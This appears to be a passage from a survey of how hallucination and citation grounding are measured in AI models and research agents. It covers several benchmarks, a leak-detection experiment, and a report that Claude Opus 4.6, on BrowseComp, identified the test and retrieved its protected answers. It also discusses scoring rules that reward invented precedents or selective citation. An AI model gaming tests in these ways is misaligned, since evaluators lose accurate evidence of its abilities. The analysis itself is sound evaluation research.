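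The penalty rule is also harder to apply to a long answer, which can be partly right. In *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a model must write an overview of about 200 words that includes three specified details, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Each correct detail earns a point, and so does abstaining from the whole question. This discourages guessing about an unfamiliar person, because a model should answer only if it expects to get more than one detail right. But when it knows enough about a person to answer, the scoring rewards guessing any detail it doesn't know, because a wrong detail and a missing one both earn nothing.

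Tests of agents can have the same flaw. In one of its tests of office work, Artificial Analysis gives agents a tool for abandoning an impossible task, with a warning not to use it just because the task is difficult. Its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. But a document that misses any criterion also fails. If a criterion requires a precedent and the agent can't find one, the agent will fail if it leaves a gap, but can pass if it invents a case and the judges don't notice.

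## What changes when the model under test can search the web?

A closed-book test measures what a model remembers, so most of its questions become easy once the model can look things up. With web search, GPT-5's reasoning version scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that this is close to the ceiling, because SimpleQA's makers estimated that about 3% of its questions were faulty. That is about 130 questions, and GPT-5 missed only about 212 in total. It may have been marked correct on some of the faulty ones, since a model that searches can find the page that a wrong reference answer came from and repeat the error.

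Older tests of long answers have the same problem. An OpenAI chart shows the reasoning version of GPT-5 with browsing hallucinating at a rate of about 1% or less on each of three such tests. These tests mostly ask about subjects that many websites cover. A useful test of a model with search needs questions whose answers are harder to find, and it must check how the model used the pages it found.

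### A test that demands sources

Fan's team at the Swiss university EPFL and other institutes released HalluHard in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming.

The legal questions mostly come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools, and a language model generated 50 more from past California bar exams. GPT-5-mini generated the research questions from the abstracts of papers from 2023 or earlier, so that the models under test had probably seen them in training. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30. The medical questions resemble written exam questions and draw on published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the British body that advises on treatment. The programming questions ask, for example, for five Scala libraries that do a particular job.

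Each conversation contains three replies from the model under test. After each of the first two, another language model plays the user and generates a follow-up question from the conversation so far. The model under test has its earlier replies in its input, including any mistakes in them. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite a source wherever the reply relies on one.

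The follow-up questions make the test more like real use but less uniform across models. Each one builds on the model's previous answer, so only the first question is the same for every model. A model that mentions an obscure court case may then be asked about it, while a vaguer model gets an easier question.

### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

For each cited claim, HalluHard separately checks whether the source exists and matches the details in the citation, and whether it supports what the model attributes to it. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

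Fan and colleagues give an example of the second kind of failure, in which a model claims that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the right paper, with the right authors and year. The paper says the opposite, since SimpleQA's questions were meant to have answers that don't change over time. Someone who only checked that the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

Both checks are strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, a citation fails if its year or page number is wrong, and a source that supports only part of a claim counts as not supporting it. Admitting uncertainty doesn't count as a hallucination. If the judge can't open a page for technical reasons, the claim doesn't count against the model.

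The two verdicts concern whether a claim is grounded in its cited source, not whether it is true. HalluHard's hallucination rate is therefore a rate of bad citations, and some unknown share of the claims with bad citations is true.

The judge also extracts only claims that come with a citation, which a model could exploit. Citing its safe statements and leaving the doubtful ones uncited would violate the instruction but lower its hallucination rate.

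### Why the judge opens the page

SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search, reads only the snippets on the results page. A snippet is usually a sentence or two that the search engine picks because it resembles the query, so the snippet tends to contain the claim's words whether or not the page as a whole supports the claim.

In the refund example, the airline's bereavement page might produce the snippet "Customers may apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue". The sentence that excludes requests after travel could be three paragraphs further down. A judge that saw only the snippet would accept the agent's claim that a traveller can apply after the trip. With technical sources, judges commonly make the opposite error and reject a supported claim, because the supporting sentence is deep inside a paper and no snippet shows it.

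HalluHard's judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini with reasoning, works through a claim as follows:

1. It extracts the claim together with its citation.
2. It writes a search query and gets five results. It then decides whether it has enough evidence or should refine the query and search again, up to five times.
3. In each round, it picks a few results to download in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
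4. A program cuts the downloaded text into blocks and uses embeddings to select those most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
5. The judge gives its two verdicts. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web by itself.

So the judge downloads whole documents but doesn't read every one in full. If the selection in step 4 misses the exception further down the airline's page, the judge will make the same mistake as SAFE.

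One claim in the validation sample was that leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, can contribute to a rare particle decay. It cited a long review article. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the article was a general review of leptoquarks. HalluHard's judge found the passage about rare decays and accepted the claim. Missing context like this explained about half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong. In the other half, the judges applied different standards for how closely a source's wording must match the claim.

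Programming needs a different procedure because a reply can define its own functions, and a judge that searched the web for one by name would wrongly report that it doesn't exist. The judge therefore reads the whole reply and fails it if it finds a package that doesn't exist, an installation command that can't work, or a call to a function or option that its package doesn't have.

### How far the judge agrees with people

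To validate the judge, two postgraduate students extracted and checked the claims in ten replies to research questions. This took about ten hours, because they had to understand the cited papers first. On the roughly 120 claims that both students had extracted, the agreement was:

| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
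| HalluHard's judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Opening pages seems to help, but this is based on very little data. The 6-point gap between HalluHard's judge and SAFE on content amounts to six or seven claims in this sample, all from ten replies in a single domain.

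In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. The reviewer decided whether each verdict was right rather than labelling the claims from scratch, which makes agreement more likely.

Most of the judge's mistakes on references came from being too strict. For example, it rejected a real physics article because the citation ended at page 644 and the publisher's record at page 645. On content, it was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a summary of a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added examples of questions a physics teacher could ask, though the other web-searching judge accepted them as a fair illustration. In a trademark case, it accepted a general rule about puns that, according to the human reviewer, the court had never stated. The two students also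 disagreed with each other about how far a paraphrase may depart from its source.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable, which seems right for comparing models whose scores are far apart. But they report overall agreement without separate rates for supported and unsupported claims, so nobody can properly correct the judge's counts. Suppose it got 88% of each kind right. The correction formula for judges would then turn a measured rate of 30% into a true rate of about 24%, and 70% into about 76%, so the real gap between two such models would be wider than the measured one.

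### How much search helped

The headline result is that the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. The only other model tested both ways was GPT-5.2 with reasoning. (Newer models have since replaced both.) The rates, in percent, were:

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search | GPT-5.2 | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
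| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average of all four | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| Average without programming | 71.5 | 30.6 | 60.9 | 45.7 |

The averages over all four domains mix two denominators. In the first three domains, the rate is the share of cited claims that fail, from a sample of up to five claims per reply. In programming, it is the share of whole replies with at least one error. These rates can't sensibly be averaged. If a reply calls ten functions and each call has a 3% chance of being wrong, the reply has a 26% chance of failing. In the last row, which leaves programming out, about 31% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims are unsupported with search and about 71% without it.

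Two of the eight results were worse with search, Claude's in programming and GPT-5.2's in law, though both increases are small enough to be due to chance. In law, GPT-5.2 gained more from reasoning than from search. Without search, its rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning switched off to 25.7% at the highest setting, although it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Claude's rate barely changed with the reasoning setting.

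The improvements in research and medicine are also large partly because, without search, a model has to cite papers and guidelines from memory, including details it may have seen once or never. Few people would ask this of a chatbot that can't look anything up. The fall from 71% to 31% is therefore good evidence that search helps a model cite sources, but weaker evidence of how much it reduces false statements in ordinary answers.

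### Real sources that don't support the claim

The separate verdicts for research questions show where search helped. The judge's instructions say that if a source doesn't exist, the content check fails as well. Subtracting one failure rate from the other therefore gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Real source, but claim unsupported |
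|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 45.2% |

With web search, GPT-5.2 and Claude both mostly stopped inventing references. The share of all GPT-5.2 claims that misrepresented a real source barely changed, but many more of its sources were now real. Among its claims with a real source, the share that the source did not support fell from 64% to 48%. For Claude, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

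The errors that remain when a model can search the web are harder for readers to catch than the ones it made without search. Anyone can discover an invented paper by searching for its title, but they have to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't contain the claimed result, and the working link makes that seem unnecessary.

These errors occurred partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. They may have had little more than an abstract or a snippet when they wrote about a paper's details. A model that searches can fail in the same way as a judge that relies on snippets.

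Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. They think this probably explains the difference between the two models' rates. If so, Claude's lower rate doesn't show that it reads more carefully. Both the model and the judge can open and summarise an encyclopedia article more easily than a technical paper. A researcher might still prefer the primary source, even if the model is more likely to have misread it.

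The comparison also excludes Gemini with search, because the judge couldn't open the links that Google's service returned, and the open-weight models, because they had no built-in search, so "best configuration" means the better of two.

### Later turns and obscure facts

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and they often saw the same incorrect citation reappear. In the research domain, 34 of GPT-5.2's 166 incorrect first-turn references reappeared later, compared with 10 of Claude Opus 4.5's 256. Most of the incorrect references were never repeated, so copying can't fully explain the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because they asked for more detail about a narrower point.

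The trend was the opposite in programming, where conversations tended to start with a broad request and then narrow to one function or error, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent things.

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a lesser-known artist or who wrote a paper with fewer than 50 citations, and others were about paintings, papers and a mountain that don't exist. Models declined to answer questions about invented things more often than questions about obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure painting leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none.

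A test that used only invented subjects would therefore overstate how well models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Search should also help most with obscure facts, provided the model searches when it needs to.

### When the answers are online too

Search also lets a model find the answers to test questions during the test, even if it never saw them in training. Researchers publish the questions so that others can use them, and the answers end up in papers, discussion threads and shared datasets.

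BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had obtained some answers from material about the benchmark instead of working them out from ordinary sources. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes two tasks in which the model, after hundreds of failed searches, inferred that such a contrived question might come from a test, identified the test and obtained the protected answers. It then confirmed the answer by an ordinary search in one task and submitted it directly in the other.

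Claude tried the same approach in 16 other tasks and failed. In four cases, it abandoned the question to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. A public answer key can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, because the agent may look for the key instead of doing the task.

The Decoder reports a rate of 0.87% for such cases when several agents worked together and 0.24% with a single agent, which comes to 11 and 3 of the 1,266 tasks. Anthropic did not treat the behaviour as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid such material. Even so, a point earned from the answer key is not evidence that an agent can find obscure information, which is what BrowseComp is supposed to test.

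The effect on the score was tiny. Anthropic's correction lowered the single-agent result from 83.97% to 83.73% and the multi-agent result from 86.81% to 86.57%, a drop of 0.24 points, or three tasks, in each case. Even if all 11 affected tasks in the multi-agent run had counted as failures, the score would have fallen by only 0.87 points.

This is reassuring about one model on one large test, where the developer looked for the problem and reported it. It is weak evidence about a test with 100 questions whose answers are all in the appendix of a popular paper. Leaked answers can raise a score by at most the share of questions that the model answers correctly only because of the leak, and an outsider who sees only the final score cannot estimate that share.

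### Auditing where a right answer came from

An evaluator with the transcript can look for pages that contain the answer key, but finding one doesn't prove that the agent needed it. The agent may already have solved the question. Comparing questions that have leaked answers with the rest can also mislead, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. Blocking the page and rerunning the test doesn't isolate the page's effect either, because it changes what else the agent finds.

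In July 2026, Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, proposed a controlled experiment instead. The same model answers the same question under three conditions:

- In the "clean" condition, it can find only the material that the test intends it to have.
- In the "gold" condition, a program adds a source that contains the right answer.
- In the "sham" condition, the program adds the same source with a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

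For the treaty question, the gold source could contain the sentence "The delegates signed on 4 May 1998", and the sham source "The delegates signed on 9 June 1996". The evaluator then compares the success rates over many questions:

$$\Delta_{GC} = \text{success}_{\text{gold}} - \text{success}_{\text{clean}} \qquad \Delta_{GS} = \text{success}_{\text{gold}} - \text{success}_{\text{sham}}$$

The first difference measures how much the score rises when the right answer is available. The sham condition controls for the effect of adding any extra source, which could change an agent's behaviour, for instance by prompting it to stop searching earlier. If the score depends on whether the planted answer is right, the agent is using that answer.

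The second difference still combines two effects. If a model succeeds on 50% of questions in the clean condition, 70% in the gold and 45% in the sham, the gold score is 25 points higher than the sham score. Of those points, 20 come from the right answer helping the model and 5 from the wrong answer misleading it.

Luo and Peng tried this on 135 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They used three small open models from 2024, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the planted answer was right than when it was wrong.

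Planting the answers also hid a difference between models. In the clean condition, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 5.0 points higher than the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. With the right answer planted, it scored 0.6 points lower, a gap too small to show which model was better. Copying an answer takes less skill than working it out, so a leak helps the weaker model catch up.

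### A leak that a detector misses

A simple way to detect leaks is to look for a source that contains both the question and the answer. Luo and Peng's detector takes each source that the agent saw and calculates the share of the question's words that it contains, and the same for the words of the agent's answer. It multiplies the two and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{suspicion} = \max_s \; r_q(s) \times r_a(s)$$

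If a source contains 80% of the question's words and the whole answer, the suspicion score is 0.8. If one source contains 80% of the question's words but none of the answer, and another contains the answer but only 10% of the question's words, the score is 0.1.

The researchers then split the leak between two planted sources, one linking the question to a meaningless code and the other linking the code to the answer. The two models tested still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher when the planted answer was right than when it was wrong. The detector, however, had AUROCs of only 0.376 and 0.142 in telling leaked successes from honest ones. Both are below 0.5, so it usually rated honest successes as more suspicious than leaked ones.

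That failure was by design, because the researchers kept only planted sources with a suspicion score of at most 0.25. The result shows that a leak can help a model without triggering this kind of detector, but not that such split leaks are common on the web. Claude's behaviour on BrowseComp suggests that capable agents can assemble an answer from several places, which makes checks on single pages less reassuring.

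The experiment measures how models respond to a planted leak, so it can't show how often leaks occur in real tests. It also requires control over what the agent's search returns. An evaluator who runs the search tool could insert gold and sham pages among the real results, but someone testing a commercial product with built-in search can't do this and has to rely on whatever sources the product discloses.

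### Blocklists, private questions and frozen copies

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to block sites that carry the test's answers, but this only works for copies the evaluator knows about. In one of the BrowseComp cases, Claude couldn't use the first copy of the answers it found and located another on a different site. Blocking an entire site also removes its legitimate pages, which on a large code or dataset platform may include the document a question is about. As Luo and Peng note, removing a source can also alter the rest of the search, so a lower score with the blocklist isn't necessarily due to the missing answers.

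Keeping the questions private stops others from posting the answers, but also from checking them. Outside experts found errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, and the same errors in a private exam might have gone unnoticed for years. Testing also exposes private questions, because every run sends them to the company that operates the model, and an agent that searches the web passes much of their wording on to a search engine. The evaluator has to trust both or keep paying people to write new questions.

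A frozen copy of the web gives every model the same pages. The evaluator can remove known leaks before the test and repeat a run a year later. In Luo and Peng's experiment, each search returned the five best matches from a fixed collection. A realistic copy would have to be much larger. Claude searched dozens of platforms in twelve languages for a single BrowseComp question, and an agent that searches this widely will soon request a page missing from the copy. Publishers who don't allow AI companies to use their pages may also object to the copy.

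Frozen pages also can't test whether an agent notices that something has changed. If the copy dates from before the airline ended refunds after travel, an agent that reports the old rule is marked correct even though that rule no longer applies. A frozen copy is good for comparing how well models search and read, but a test of current facts needs the live web and an answer key that someone keeps up to date.

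## Can an agent's research report be fact-checked?

Some agents search the web to write a research report, a long document with citations. The report needs the same checks as a short answer with sources, but it contains many more claims, often in a field where few people can judge them. In a pilot study reported in *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) at Duke University and Amazon found that one report can contain hundreds of checkable claims and that a difficult claim can take hours to settle.

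The evidence needed to check a claim is rarely in one place. One report stated that the PILLAR trial found in 2024 that 75% of its US participants preferred an injection to daily pills for preventing HIV. The cited press release doesn't mention the trial, and the trial's registry entry listed an estimated completion date of December 2025. The figure sounded plausible because other studies had found similar preferences.

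Many sentences in an agent's report have no citation because they draw a conclusion from several sources. One report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. No single page is enough to verify that claim, so the specialist who checked it read recent reviews of the field, found none that established it, and marked it inconclusive.

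A citation can also be accurate but out of date. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports it, but later studies with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A report would pass a grounding check if it cited only the older study, or if the agent deliberately picked studies that supported its claims.

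### Specialists and hidden controls

An automatic checker for such reports needs gold labels. DeepFact, published in March 2026, tested how reliable specialists' labels are. Its specialists were PhD students with first-author papers in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three research agents from 2025 wrote reports on these questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so apparently only five specialists took part.

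They judged about 40 sentences per report, selected to favour important ones and ones that an automatic checker had flagged. A sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was. Mixed in were 143 control claims with known answers:

- The team made 120 of them by altering real sentences from the reports, using types of error seen in the pilot study. One alteration swapped the authors of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The team only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch.
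- The other 23 were unaltered sentences with a narrow claim and an explicit citation. A language model checked that the cited source supported the sentence, and then a person did.

The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They reported high confidence but judged only 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Only 23 of the test claims were sound and the other 120 had been altered, so at least 33 of the 56 mistakes were altered claims that the specialists accepted.

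### Audit first, then score

Huang and colleagues concluded that the answer key should be open to challenge, and proposed a procedure called audit-then-score:

1. The specialists' own verdicts form the first version of the key.
2. A verifier checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its verdict and its evidence.
3. An auditor, here the specialist, compares this with the reasoning behind the current label and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
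4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the key, and the evaluator scores the verifier against that version.

The specialists went through three rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, without knowing how good each one was. Their accuracy on the controls rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The paper also breaks down who corrected whom. Its percentages correspond to the following numbers of controls, and the totals match the first of the three rounds:

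| Specialist alone | Verifier | Specialist after the audit | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The specialists got 115 controls right, compared with the 104 they would have got right by adopting every verdict of the verifier. They did better because they accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and rejected 19 of the 23 that would have misled them. This is good evidence that they were weighing the arguments.

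The specialists and the team's own annotators spent more than 400 hours on the benchmark, which has 944 claims from 20 reports. That is about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds, so the 60.8% reflects how specialists perform at a pace that is practical for a project. They might do much better with unlimited time.

The first pass took 65.5% of the experts' time on the test set. As disputes were resolved, the number of claims needing work fell from 361 in the first audit round to 247 in the second and 182 in the third. The team calculated that auditing a random three quarters of the disputes would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost as high as auditing all of them.

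### How much do the controls show?

Because 120 of the 143 controls were false, rejecting all of them would have scored 84%, well above the specialists' first result and slightly above their result after one audit. The specialists' rise to 90.9% could therefore partly reflect a growing tendency to reject claims. The final score doesn't rule this out, since all 13 remaining mistakes could be wrong rejections of the 23 sound claims.

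Altered sentences may also be harder or easier to catch than an agent's own errors. A specialist can easily overlook a swapped pair of authors in a sentence that otherwise reads well. But each altered claim contains a definite error, while many doubtful claims in real reports are overstatements on which specialists could reasonably differ. The controls seem sound, as the specialists later confirmed 99.3% of them when they saw how the team had made them.

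The experiment had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without a verifier's help, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. It also apparently had only one specialist per field, so it can't show how much specialists differ.

More seriously, auditors may come to miss the same errors as the verifiers. The procedure reopens a claim only when the verifier disagrees with the key. In the first round, the specialists and the verifier were both wrong about 16 controls, and none of those labels changed. Later verifiers can expose some of these errors, but two of the three verifiers were versions of the same system and searched in the same way. Ordinary claims have no known answer, so nobody can count the errors that the specialist and the verifier share.

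About a month later, the specialists relabelled the ordinary claims and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. But they could see the verifiers' verdicts while relabelling, which makes this a weak test of whether those verdicts had misled them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the answer key to the tendencies of particular verifiers, and they plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

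### What the verifiers got right

The team's verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context and searches Google with up to five queries. It summarises the pages it finds, then rereads each one to answer detailed questions about the claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more. A cheaper version checks related claims together.

The table compares it with SAFE and VeriScore, which rely on search snippets, and with GPT-Researcher, a report-writing agent that the team adapted to check reports. Every row except the last uses GPT-4.1. Precision and recall are for the label "supported", so low recall means that a verifier rejects many sound claims.

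| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim | Cost of 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible | negligible |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | negligible | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 | $36 |
| DeepFact-Eval, in groups of ten | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 | $42 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 | $232 |
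| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | not stated | not stated |

About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both SAFE and VeriScore. Both reject too many supported claims because they tend to call a claim unsupported when no snippet contains the evidence. Judging by the published rates, SAFE catches about four in five of the unsupported claims, roughly as many as DeepFact-Eval, but it also rejects 59% of the supported ones, compared with 12% for DeepFact-Eval.

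Some of this comes from how the team converted the scores. SAFE judges atomic claims, and a sentence fails if SAFE rejects any claim in it. A checker with an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim will fail 59% of accurate four-claim sentences (1 − 0.8⁴). SAFE may therefore be better at judging single claims than its result here suggests.

GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake. It accepts nearly all supported claims, but also about three quarters of the unsupported ones, because it treats a source on the same topic as support. Letting it search more deeply raised the cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

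Suppose a report has 200 claims and 20 of them are unsupported. DeepFact-Eval would flag about 16 of those and 21 sound ones, so a person would have to read 37 claims instead of 200. Four unsupported claims would slip through. SAFE would also catch about 16, but with 107 false alarms, which saves the reader much less work. The $232 for DeepFact-Eval is expensive for a routine check but cheap next to a specialist. At 25 minutes per claim and the roughly $30 an hour that the specialists received, 200 claims would cost about $2,500. (The model prices date from December 2025.)

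The comparison somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval, because the team scored it against labels it had helped to revise. Whenever a specialist accepted its argument, its verdict became the right answer. The team did not use SAFE or VeriScore to revise the labels. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 27 points, but it makes 83.4% and 87.2% less certain as estimates of accuracy on new reports.

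Results on older datasets offer a partial check of the verifier, DeepFact-Eval. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in a sample from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Huang and colleagues raised this figure to an estimated 94.7% after reviewing the 29 disagreements. In 12 of them, the dataset's own evidence didn't justify its label. Experts could settle ten of the other 17 and sided with the verifier in four of those ten. The team assumed the same share for all 17. But it reviewed only the disagreements, so it couldn't find cases where the label and the verifier were both wrong.

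DeepFact-Eval still misses details. It accepted a sentence saying that researchers train special models to grade long texts, because the cited paper describes an earlier work as doing this. The earlier work used existing language models as judges, and DeepFact-Eval hadn't checked whether the cited paper described it correctly.

### Checking statements without a citation

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) used a similar approach on many more reports, without specialists to provide the labels. Its fact-checker divides a report into parts and extracts statements about numbers, events, dates, places or people, whether or not they have a citation. An agent running on GPT-5-mini then searches the web for up to 30 steps and labels each statement Right, Wrong or Unknown.

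The team tested nine research agents on 100 tasks each. The table gives results for six of these systems, all from 2025 and since superseded, with the shares worked out from the average counts per report:

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
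| OpenAI | 46.0 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

The main score is the share of statements labelled Right, but the rest aren't all false. The checker did not confirm 41% of Perplexity's statements, but it found evidence against only 15%. A label of Unknown can mean that the agent invented something or that the checker failed to find an obscure source.

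Gemini and DeepSeek had almost the same share of Right statements, but Gemini's reports contained far more statements. A Gemini report had on average 67 confirmed statements and four wrong ones, and a DeepSeek report had 19 and two. DeepSeek would therefore suit someone who wants as few errors as possible in a document, although Gemini had the lower error rate.

A report's accuracy also had little relation to how highly a judge rated it. Manus had the highest share of Right statements but ranked second to last on a separate score for coverage, insight, clarity and similar qualities.

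Four experts labelled 80 statements to validate the checker. The checker agreed with them on 73%, counting Wrong and Unknown as one class, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. About 70% of all statements in the study were labelled Right. If the checker and the experts had both used that label 70% of the time in this sample, they would have agreed on 58% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.36.

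Wang and colleagues then had an expert re-examine 20 disputed statements with help from GPT-5.2, and the expert agreed with the checker on 70% of them. As in DeepFact, people working alone had apparently made many of the mistakes. But GPT-5.2 was not a neutral assistant, because it comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini and the two may share errors.

The checker extracts statements such as "The trial enrolled 413 students" but not ones such as "this method is the most promising", which contain no number, date or name to look up. A report could therefore get a high score when its details are correct but its conclusion is unjustified.

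### Conclusions that are stronger than the evidence

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines these conclusions and calls one "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole warrants something weaker or narrower. One report concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than an approach built around the image generator Stable Diffusion. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the token model's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, but also that the token model scored lower on an automatic test.

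Their method first extracts about seven main conclusions from each report. One agent searches all the cited documents for support, and another searches them for exceptions, limits and contrary results. A language model groups the findings by topic, and a judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers count a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

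Across four sets of tasks, 85 to 93% of the conclusions in Gemini Deep Research's reports reached that level, compared with 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search and 23 to 32% for OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6. Gemini cited the most documents, which gave the sceptical agent more material to search for objections. But among reports by the same system, those with more citations were no more smoothed, which suggests that the number of documents isn't the main cause.

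Singha Roy and colleagues think that agents smooth partly because they don't read their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Yet it was one of the two systems that smoothed least, so how much a system reads can't explain the differences between systems.

Other error analyses also find that the main problem arises after the search. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that require calculations from many sources, attributes 12 to 14% of errors to retrieval and more than 70% to faulty derivations and poor calibration, such as giving an exact figure that the evidence doesn't justify. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but their claims were less reliable and became less accurate when the models searched more.

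The type of error can differ greatly between agents. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 examine the transcripts of two agent frameworks on 100 tasks each:

| Problem found | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Content without support in the sources | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
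| Drifted away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

A run can have several problems, so the columns add up to more than 100. The two frameworks need different fixes, since one loses track of the request and the other fills gaps with invented material. It is less clear which framework is better, because Open Deep Research ran on GPT-5, which was also the judge, while Step Deep Research ran on a different model. Differences in their results could come from the models, or from GPT-5 judging its own output leniently.

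### Coverage and preference

None of these checks penalises a report for leaving something out. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures only such omissions. Starting from a Wikipedia article, a program follows links for up to three steps and builds a tree of related subjects. A language model writes a research question from part of the tree, and a judge then checks whether the report covers each of the roughly 300 connections in that part. The overall score combines breadth, which is how many main directions the report covers, with depth, which is how far it follows them.

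Claude Opus 5 scored highest of 16 agents in October 2026, with 57.0%. The judge agreed well with people (macro F1 0.893), but it checked only for expected content, so a report wouldn't lose points for ten added false statements or gain any for an important finding missing from the Wikipedia tree. Claude Opus 4.8 helped build the trees and wrote the questions and criteria. When the team rebuilt ten tasks with a model from another company, Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points.

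A reader choosing between two reports may care more about usefulness than factual accuracy. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks. Its evaluator scores each report against task-specific criteria and also compares pairs of reports. It agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs. The evaluator can check claims against the web, but it checks only those that might change its judgment, and the results don't form a separate score. This reduces the amount of checking, but a report can win despite dozens of small errors that the evaluator never checked.

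### Whether the sources deserve trust

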